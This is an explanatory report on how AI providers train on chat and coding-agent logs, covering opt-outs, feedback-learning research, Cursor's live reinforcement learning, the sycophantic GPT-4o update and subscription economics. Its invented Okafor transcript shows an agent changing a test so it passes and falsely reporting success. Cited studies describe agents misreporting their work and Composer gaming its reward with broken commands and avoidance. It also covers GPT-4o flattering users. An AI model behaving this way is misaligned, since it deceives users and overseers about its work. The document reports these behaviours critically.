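# Training AI models on chat-assistant logs: whether subscriptions pay for data, and what users can do

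## Chat logs, types of account and model training

A chat assistant is a program that answers requests using a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of writing to continue a piece of text. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. About half of American adults say they have used an AI tool, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

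The companies behind these assistants keep records of the conversations, and many use them to build later models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, though the researchers could read only what the companies publish. King later told ABC News that outsiders do not really know what data the companies remove before training or how they clean the rest.

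### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation, and it holds a good deal more than the words on the screen. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, the company collects prompts (what the user types) and uploaded files, images and audio. It also collects the time of each request, the type of device, the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly locates it), the user's feedback on replies, and account details such as name, date of birth and payment information. An invented log might look like this:

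| Part of the log | Content |
|---|---|
| Account | Maria Keller, born 1988, ChatGPT Plus, credit card on file |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:14 |
| Connection | Phone app, IP address in Columbus, Ohio |
| Prompt | My landlord is keeping my deposit. Write him a firm letter. |
| File | Her lease, 12 pages, with names, address and signatures |
| Reply | A 200-word letter that cites clause 9 of the lease |
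| Rating | Thumbs-up |

Ms Keller typed eleven words, but the log also contains her home address, her signature and the name of her landlord, all from the file she uploaded. The landlord agreed to nothing and may never have used ChatGPT. King and colleagues found that developers may train on uploaded files too, so the file matters as much as the prompt. Coding agents, which read and change software on the user's behalf, leave a much longer log, called a transcript, which includes the files they opened and the commands they ran.

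### How a model learns from text

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. Developers train a model by changing its weights in stages, and they could in principle use material from chat logs at any stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first, the model's guesses are close to random. The training program compares each guess with the word that actually follows in the text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. If the model gave "right" a 2 in 100 chance, it will give it a little more next time. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than ten trillion tokens of text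 in the training data for their models GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages through repetition on that scale.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions, as an exam paper does, instead of answering it. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant. One method is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a much smaller set of prompts paired with good replies. If Ms Keller's exchange went into that set, the model would become more likely to respond to a request like hers with a similar letter.

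In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same prompt instead of copying an existing one. Each reply gets a score, or reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so. The reward can come from people who choose the better of two replies, from a second model that imitates such choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A chat log can supply the prompt alone, as a realistic problem to practise on. It can also supply evidence of what the user liked, such as Ms Keller's thumbs-up.

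Providers confirm that customers' material goes into training. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on, with a section on user data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "no" for training on interactions with the model itself and "yes" for interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. It adds that privacy settings and opt-outs apply. Anthropic ticked "yes" for both in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and limits the use to people who send feedback or otherwise allow it. Anthropic also includes "prompts and preference data" from reinforcement learning in its description of the training text, without specifying how much came from customers.

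Customers can learn from the two summaries that chats may be used in training, but not how many are used or at which stage. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project, which grades these documents from A+ to F, gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+.

Contrary to a common belief, a model does not keep conversations in a searchable archive. OpenAI describes training as an adjustment of weights that leaves no copies behind, which is slightly oversimplified. On the same page, the company says it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of the model repeating its training data, so it evidently regards such repetition, which researchers call memorisation, as possible.

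### Four ways to get access

People reach the same models through different contracts, and the contract usually decides whether the provider may train on what they type.

| Way of access | Buyer and terms | Examples | Usual position on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | An individual, consumer terms | ChatGPT Free, Claude Free | Provider may train unless the user refuses |
| Paid personal plan | An individual, consumer terms, monthly fee | ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Claude Pro and Max | Same as the free plan |
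| Business account | An organisation, commercial terms | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, Claude for Work | No training by default |
| API | A developer or organisation, commercial terms, price per token | OpenAI API, Anthropic API | No training by default |

The API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive the reply, without needing a chat window.

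On data sharing, OpenAI and Anthropic both group free and paid consumer plans together and treat organizational accounts and the API separately. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of early November 2026, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for business accounts and the API. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API.

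The terms that apply depend on the type of account, whatever it is used for. A solicitor who uses Claude Max for clients' affairs has a personal account, while a hobbyist who spends a few pence on the API comes under commercial terms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counts as personal when its user signs in with a personal plan. A business account keeps chats out of training, but it may expose them to an employer, since under OpenAI's policy the account's administrators may be able to read members' chats.

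Under an opt-out arrangement, the provider uses the data unless the person refuses; under an opt-in arrangement, it uses the data only if the person agrees. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in.

Anthropic's arrangement for personal accounts is harder to label. In 2025 the company showed existing users a pop-up window and gave them until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users the choice to allow training. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the same change as training by default unless the user opts out. An arrangement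 works as an opt-out, whatever the provider calls it, if training goes ahead for someone who clicks through without reading.

Feedback can allow companies to train on chats that would otherwise be excluded, on both consumer and commercial accounts. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also reserves the right to train on material that commercial customers report through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

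### Five uses of the same log

A provider can use a single chat log in five ways: to answer the user, remember the user, train models, monitor safety and advertise. The training switch in a user's settings controls only training, with exceptions such as the one for feedback, although people who find the switch often assume that it controls all five uses.

To answer a user, the provider's software passes the current conversation to the model, which calculates a reply without changing its weights. If a user corrects a mistake and the assistant avoids it for the rest of the chat, it does so because the correction is now part of the text passed to the model. This is easily mistaken for learning. No privacy setting can turn off this use of the conversation, because the model needs the text to reply.

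Memory carries details from one chat into the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes about the user, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory shapes the replies that one account receives, whereas training changes a model that everybody uses. OpenAI offers memory in ChatGPT Business but by default does not train on those customers' conversations or memories. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train on remembered information while the training setting is on. Turning off memory does not turn off training, and ChatGPT keeps what it remembers when a user turns off training.

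ChatGPT's training setting is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". When a user turns it off, new conversations are not used for training, but the chat history remains. Users who want to remove old chats have to delete them separately.

Opting out of training doesn't stop safety monitoring. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI may monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Authorised staff and contractors may look at a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshooting, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out removes only the last reason. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may train on conversations flagged for safety review even without the user's permission, and may use them to train models for the team that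 enforces its rules.

Advertising is the newest of the five at OpenAI, which began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and one paid plan, Go, but not on Plus, Pro or business accounts. Ads have their own controls, and users who turn off personalisation will still see ads that match the current chat. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not conversations.

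An example King gave Stanford HAI shows why it helps to treat advertising and training separately. Someone asks an assistant for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, the company's systems classify the person as being in vulnerable health, and the person then sees ads for medicines. The example is hypothetical, and OpenAI rules out ads beside conversations about personal health. But a company could do this without training a model, using only the log and a system that draws inferences from it, so a user who had switched training off would be no better protected.

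### What the user has to decide

Users first have to decide whether to allow training on their chats at all. The decision depends partly on what providers gain from conversations and how they process them, and partly on whether the data helps to pay for cheap subscriptions. Users have to weigh any benefit against the risk that a later model might repeat something from their chats, and the separate risk that the stored logs might reveal more about them than they intended, to the company or to anyone else who obtains the logs.

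The first practical choice is the type of account, because a business account or the API may make the training switch unnecessary. Someone who stays on a personal account then has to turn off the switch and check from time to time that it has stayed off. Because OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, anyone with a long history also has to decide whether to use legal rights to object or to have older data deleted. Settings do little to protect a password or a client's medical file that is already in the log, so users also have to decide what to keep out of the chat.

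People who want to share their data can do so selectively. OpenAI lets organisations that use its API share feedback, test data or full inputs and outputs, from one project or all of them. Someone with a personal account can do something similar by leaving training off and rating occasional replies, provided the whole conversation around each one is suitable to share.

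## How providers turn conversations into training data

Before training a model on a conversation, the provider has to decide whether it may use the log, then clean it, judge whether the reply was good, and convert the result into a format suitable for training. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about how they do this. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, has described its method in some detail. Meta and several universities have tested other methods on public collections of conversations.

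### Selecting and cleaning the logs

Account terms first determine which conversations a provider can use for training. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has published an unusually clear list of the data it may use. Since 24 April 2026, it may train on "interaction data" from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out. That covers prompts, the code Copilot processed, suggestions the user accepted or changed, comments, file names, project structure, how the user navigates the project, and ratings. The policy excludes the Business and Enterprise plans.

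In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises not to train on private repositories (projects that only chosen people can see) "at rest", meaning the copies on its servers. But if a developer opens such a project and asks Copilot about it, GitHub can still train on the snippets sent to the model.

Timing also affects which conversations Anthropic can use for training. Its 2025 terms cover chats and coding sessions that a user starts or resumes after agreeing to training, so asking one more question in an old chat makes that chat eligible. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

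Anthropic then automatically separates the logs from the user's ID, such as an email address, and runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Separating the ID doesn't change the text of the conversation, so Ms Keller's name would still be on the first page of her lease unless the filter caught it. Anthropic gives no error rate for the filter, which makes it harder to judge whether a model could later repeat something a user typed.

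Developers also filter out the many conversations that contain little a model could learn from, so a log can be eligible for training and never be used. Researchers outside the companies mostly work with WildChat, a public set of over a million ChatGPT conversations, collected by offering users free access in exchange for their logs. In 2024, researchers built a smaller set, WildFeedback, by searching WildChat for conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction or asked for a correction or revision. They kept about 3%, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026).

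### Finding out whether a reply worked

A raw log doesn't label replies as good or bad. Users sometimes give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, but much more often the evidence is implicit, as when they repeat the question, complain, or accept the answer and move on.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat. In 26.51% of them, users tried again and gave some feedback, by adding a detail or objecting to the reply. That share rose to 83.15% after the fifth message in a conversation. Only 1.25% of all the messages contained praise. A model trained on feedback from chats would therefore learn mostly from users' objections and added details.

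Some complaints are more informative than others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four categories from earlier work. If Ms Keller is unhappy with her letter, she might rephrase her request ("Write it again, and be firm"), point out a mistake ("Clause 9 is about pets"), point out a mistake and correct it ("Clause 9 is about pets, deposits are in clause 14"), or ask for something missing ("How long does he have to pay?"). The correction is the most useful because it contains the right answer.

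Software has to find these messages, and early attempts did it badly. Liu and colleagues marked the feedback in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do the same. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Later models do better if their output is checked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. The first pass produced 29,896 candidates. The model then checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim and discarded nearly half. Human reviewers checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and accepted 93% of that sample.

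### One coding transcript, from request to label

Suppose Tom Okafor, who runs an online shop for bicycle parts, uses a coding agent on a personal account with training switched on. His project has twelve tests, short programs that run the shop's code and check the results. The session is invented, but real transcripts contain the same kinds of steps.

| Step | What the transcript records |
|---|---|
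| 1. Request | "Take 10% off orders of €100 or more." |
| 2. Reading | The agent opens the checkout code and the tests |
| 3. First attempt | The agent writes: discount if total > 100 |
| 4. Test run | 11 of 12 pass; an order of exactly €100 should cost €90 but costs €100 |
| 5. Second attempt | The agent changes the test so that it expects €100; 12 of 12 pass |
| 6. Report | "Done. All tests pass." |
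| 7. Correction | "No, the test was right. Put it back and fix the code." |
| 8. Third attempt | The agent restores the test and writes: discount if total >= 100; 12 of 12 pass |
| 9. Acceptance | Mr Okafor saves the change to the project's permanent history |

The failed test in step 4 shows that the first attempt was wrong and which case it got wrong. A program that only looked for passing tests would then label step 5 a success, because the agent had changed the test so that it passed. Mr Okafor's message in step 7 shows that this label is wrong. He saved the code in step 9, which suggests that the third attempt was right. A language model that reads the whole session can label steps 3 to 6 bad and step 8 good. It needs the whole session because the complaint in step 7 makes sense only alongside the earlier steps.

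The simplest way for the provider to use this result is as a fine-tuning example that pairs the request and the original files with the code from step 8. But training on assistants' replies indiscriminately can make a model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the assistants' replies in WildFeedback, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9 to 18.9. AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge and measures how often it prefers the tested model's replies to those of a reference model. Many of the replies in WildFeedback came from older and weaker models, and users had objected in more than half of the conversations.

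A preference pair also includes the bad attempt. The training program gets the request with two replies, the bad one that changed the test and the better one that repaired the code, and adjusts the weights to make the better reply more probable relative to the bad one. In one method that Jin and colleagues tried, the model uses the user's complaint to rewrite its own earlier reply, and the original and the rewrite become the pair, so the better reply doesn't have to be in the log.

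A provider with many thousands of pairs can train a reward model, a second model that scores replies during reinforcement learning. If developers often object when an agent changes a test to make it pass, the reward model will give that behaviour a low score, even in projects outside its training data.

The fourth use is a practice task. The provider restores Mr Okafor's project to its state before step 3, gives the model his request, and runs the original tests on whatever it produces. A model can attempt the task hundreds of times using this one log, and it earns a reward each time the tests pass.

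Building such tasks is difficult. For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and kept only 109, just under 1%. Fixed rules removed sessions with too little conversation, no real changes to the code, or no usable public project behind them. A language model then rejected those whose main result depended on something outside the project, such as private passwords or a live website. Finally, an agent rebuilt each remaining project in a sealed environment, at the exact version the developer had used, and wrote tests for it. Wu and colleagues use the tasks to compare agents, but a training task needs the same parts.

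Meta also had to simulate the developer, because Mr Okafor's objection in step 7 would make no sense to an agent that got the discount right the first time. The simulated user has a list of what the real developer wanted and when he spoke up, and it stays silent unless the new agent gives it a reason to speak. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a similar simulator built from 89 sessions. Sixteen people used it to replay their own sessions with several agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents afterwards. A log can therefore preserve enough of a particular person's preferences to test a model against them later.

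Kleine Buening and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, do without labels altogether. Their method calculates the probability of each token in the model's original reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message already in view. The learning signal for a token is the logarithm of the ratio:

signal = log (probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model first gave the symbol ">" in step 3 a probability of 60%, but only 5% after reading "the test was right, fix the code". The signal is log(0.05 ÷ 0.60), about −2.5, so training makes the symbol less probable there. If Mr Okafor had asked about the weather instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal, the signal would be close to zero, and the model would hardly change.

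### Why coding transcripts are richer than chats

Ms Keller may copy her letter and never mention it again, and her log does not show whether the landlord paid. Mr Okafor's transcript shows a failure, its cause, the repair and his acceptance of it. Nicholas Vincent (2026) sees this difference as one reason coding agents have become so good, in his January essay *The Coding Agent Data Deal*. He points out that it has always been hard to tell whether users of search engines and chatbots were satisfied. A coding agent runs the tests and reads the error messages, and the user then tries the software and reports what is broken.

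Vincent calls this work "data labor". A company could pay people to write problems, check the answers and explain the mistakes, but users of coding agents do this unpaid while working on their own projects. In his account, the process reinforces itself. Agents make tests easy to write, so hobbyists who never bothered with them now have them, and the tests make their transcripts more useful for training. Even if a user tried to prevent this by keeping the tests in a separate folder and running them in secret, their next request would usually reveal whether the last piece of code had worked. Vincent also speculates that companies sell cheap subscriptions partly to get this data.

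He describes the essay as speculative, and later evidence only partly supports him. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection by Baumann and colleagues of sessions that developers agreed to share, held more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls in September 2026. That is roughly nine actions, such as opening a file or running a command, for every message a person typed. It also links each session to the code the developer saved and records which lines the agent wrote. In an earlier version, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 41% of turns and that 44% of the agents' code survived into the saved project. The data behind these figures provide a label for almost every line of code, which no chat log could do.

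The transcripts record failures much more reliably than repairs, though. Among the 16,118 objections that Tang and colleagues studied, the log showed the problem solved in only 9.33%, and in 91.49% of those cases the developer had to spell out the correction. In 22.58% of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, as in step 6 of Mr Okafor's session, often by announcing success too early. A provider that trusted "all tests pass" would therefore train on many false labels. If a developer fixes a line by hand without mentioning it, the conversation doesn't record the fix, although the maker of the editor may still see it.

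### Does feedback make a model better?

Liu and colleagues got mixed results. They took requests from real conversations and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new replies. For some requests it saw only what the user had asked. For others it also saw the user's complaint about the first reply. They then fine-tuned small models on 20,000 such conversations at a time and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with training data from WildChat:

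| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to requests that led to a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Praise was also an unreliable training signal. In the second collection they studied, which comes from a website where people compare chatbots, many of the users who praised a reply had just gotten the model to break its rules.

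Jin and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. Ten people compared its replies before and after training. They preferred the trained version's replies 72.6% of the time for the method that used rewritten replies, and 74.0% of the time for a method in which a reward model scored replies against a profile of the user. Meta built each profile from that user's earlier conversations. Removing bad rewrites and poor prompts raised the model's gain on the researchers' test of real users' requests from 2.5 points to 23.4.

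On AlpacaEval, the untrained model scored 20.9. Training with the personal profiles raised the score to 77.9, but a control trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward model, which had no information about the users, reached 77.0. The rewriting method scored 35.2 with the user's complaint and 34.7 without it. The complaints and profiles mattered more when replies were judged on how well they suited the particular user. The users' questions were therefore useful for training in general, while their reactions mainly taught the model their tastes.

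Jin and colleagues also trained on conversations from 1,268 people and on an equal amount of data from only ten. The larger group gave better results. Many ordinary users are therefore more useful to a provider than a few heavy ones, and one person's refusal has very little effect.

The ETH Zurich method gave smaller but broader improvements. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, about 50,000 exchanges. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it improved by one to three points on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge. When they instead used 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points and its mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

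Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that such studies underrate feedback because their judges are language models, which can miss the mistakes that feedback helps to fix. They asked a large and a small model to improve replies that real users had criticised. The large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases on its own and in 89% when it could read the criticism, compared with 26% and 53% for the small model. They then took the cases that each model had fixed only when it could read the criticism, and asked a strong model which of the two replies was better. It picked the corrected reply in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

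This is a serious objection to the scores above, with two reservations. First, "fixed" here means that the new reply dealt with the user's criticism, which favours the version that had read it. The automatic check for this agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations, though it agreed much better on replies in which the researchers had planted errors, and there the gap between the two versions remained. Second, Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved single replies and trained no model. Their sorting of the criticism does fit Meta's result about taste: 47.9% of it would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and the rest was specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

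The three studies that trained models used small ones, and the WildChat conversations were with versions of ChatGPT now several generations old. None of this work can show what a leading company gains from its own logs.

### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor has come closest to publishing that. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and a press of the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on the results of more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

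0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance receives −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, since reactions to an older version are less informative about how the new one will behave. Cursor therefore released an updated model and collected fresh data within two hours. Old logs are much less useful for this kind of training, though they can still supply prompts and practice tasks.

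By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for signs of decline and releases it. Cursor trains Composer mostly on simulated projects but, according to the post, adds real ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These effects are modest, and the post omits the number of users, but they were measured on people doing their own work rather than estimated by a judge model.

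Live training also caused problems that Cursor had to fix by hand. At first the company discarded cases in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts weren't penalized, so Cursor began to count them as failures. Later Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't changed the reward again.

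### Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Ratings contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

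According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several rewards during reinforcement learning, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed.

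The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. One of the measures in that trial was the thumbs-up rating, so the preference for agreeable answers that had affected the training also affected the test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add a test for sycophancy.

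OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Liu and colleagues' experience with praise supports him. A rating records how a user felt about a reply when it arrived, while code that a developer keeps for a week has had to work. Providers therefore have good reason to prefer implicit evidence, which users supply without pressing a button.

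### What providers keep to themselves

Users can learn from providers' announcements and help pages which accounts are eligible, roughly what kind of data the company takes, and what it hopes to improve. Anthropic hopes to improve coding, analysis, reasoning and the detection of harmful content. OpenAI has confirmed that it used ratings as a reward in training. GitHub reports that data from Microsoft employees brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

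Like the EU training summaries, these documents do not include how many chats the companies use or for which training stage. No provider has released a comparison between a leading model trained with customers' logs and the same model trained without them, which would be the most useful figure because it would show how much the logs add.

Coding transcripts are probably the most valuable logs a provider gets from personal accounts, and a short chat about a landlord's letter is probably among the least valuable, though this is a guess based on published experiments. In the test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, criticism improved the small model by 27 points but the large one by only 19, because the large model found more of the mistakes itself. If that holds for still stronger models, ordinary corrections in chats become less useful every year. Cursor's reason for training on live use suggests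 that real projects and the people who work on them are harder to replace.

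## Working out whether a cheap subscription pays for data

A developer on a $200 plan can run a coding agent for hours a day and use far more computing than $200 would buy through the API. Vincent guessed in *The Coding Agent Data Deal* that data is part of the reason companies allow this. Kilo goes further in *The New AI Problem Is a Lack of New Data* and claims that the big companies compete for developers' data, with subscription revenue second. Kilo could still be right, although it sells a rival coding agent, trains no models and gains when developers distrust its competitors.

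The claim holds only if providers lose money on subscriptions, or at least earn less than they could, and accept this mainly because they want the logs. Some measurements bear on how much providers earn or lose, but their motive has to be inferred from prices, usage limits and what the companies tell investors.

### Six plans run to their limits

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and the economics of AI, bought six personal plans, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. It ran long coding tasks on each until the weekly limit stopped it, then worked out what the same tokens would have cost through the API. That sum is the plan's API-equivalent value. Many people believed that a $200 plan topped out at about $2,000 of tokens a month, according to the firm's post, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. SemiAnalysis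 found about $8,000 for Claude Max 20x and $14,000 for ChatGPT Pro 20x. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026), an analysis on a site that tracks AI models and their prices, lists all six results:

| Plan | Monthly price | API-equivalent value at the limit | Value per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | $20 |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | $20 |
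| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | $40 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | $35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | $35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | $70 |

The larger values in the table are exact multiples of the smaller ones. The values for Claude Max 5x and 20x are five and twenty times the value for Claude Pro, matching their names, and OpenAI's plans follow the same pattern. The table may therefore contain only two independent measurements, one for each company. The most expensive plans give the largest discount because usage rises faster than price. A subscriber who moves from Claude Pro to Max 20x pays ten times as much for twenty times the use.

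These figures are maximums, and a subscriber who stays below the limit gets less for the same money. They also change with list prices. In June Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. By November it charged $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm. The same number of Opus tokens is now worth a fifth less at API prices, although the subscriber gets no less.

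### When a subscriber costs more than they pay

It costs a provider less to serve tokens than it charges for them through the API. Let P be the price of a plan, V its API-equivalent value at the limit, and g the API gross margin, meaning the share of the API price that remains after the cost of serving the tokens. A subscriber who runs the plan to its limit costs the provider V(1 − g). One who uses only a share u of the limit costs u × V(1 − g). The provider breaks even when that cost equals the price, so the break-even utilisation is

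u* = P / (V(1 − g))

SemiAnalysis took g to be 75%. On that assumption the $8,000 of tokens in Claude Max 20x costs $2,000 to serve, and $200 divided by $2,000 gives a break-even point of 10%. For ChatGPT Pro 20x the cost is $3,500 and the break-even point 5.7%. TechSpot reported these as the levels of use above which the top plans lose money. Other margins give very different answers:

| Value per dollar paid | Plans | Break-even if g = 50% | if g = 75% | if g = 90% |
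|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Claude Pro, Max 5x | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| $35 | ChatGPT Plus, Pro 5x | 5.7% | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| $40 | Claude Max 20x | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| $70 | ChatGPT Pro 20x | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

DSHR's Blog (2026) finds it implausible that providers have a 75% margin, which would mean charging four times what tokens cost them. It puts the subsidy at up to 40 times the subscription fee for Anthropic and up to 70 times for OpenAI. These multiples are upper limits, because they are right only if the API price is no higher than the cost of serving.

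CodeSOTA argues the opposite. It starts from figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in February 2025 about its own service, then scales them for a larger model, faster and more expensive chips, and idle capacity, drawing each factor at random 100,000 times. The middle estimate is $2.41 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million on Opus at the time, which would be a margin of about 90%. But CodeSOTA had to guess the size of the American models, at anywhere from 1.5 to 10 times DeepSeek's, and a larger guess gives a higher cost.

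CodeSOTA also tried to estimate how much subscribers use, based on gross margins reported by the news site The Information, which were about 33% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. It assumed that the API had a 92% margin and brought in 40% of revenue, and it treated every subscription as if it were Claude Max 20x. Under those assumptions, subscribers would have to use between 20% and 35% of their limits on average to produce the reported margins.

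Anthropic's own accounts do not fit this. The company published them on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn went through the figures in Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) (roughly, "After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). In 2025, customers who pay by use brought in about 83% of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions about 17%. If the API margin was 92% and the overall margin 40%, the margin on subscriptions, m, has to satisfy

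0.83 × 0.92 + 0.17 × m = 0.40

which makes m about −2.1. Anthropic would have spent more than three dollars on serving subscribers for every dollar they paid, and by CodeSOTA's cost figures the average subscriber would have used 98% of the limit. Nobody would believe that. Either the API margin in 2025 was well below 92%, or the reported 40% covers other costs too.

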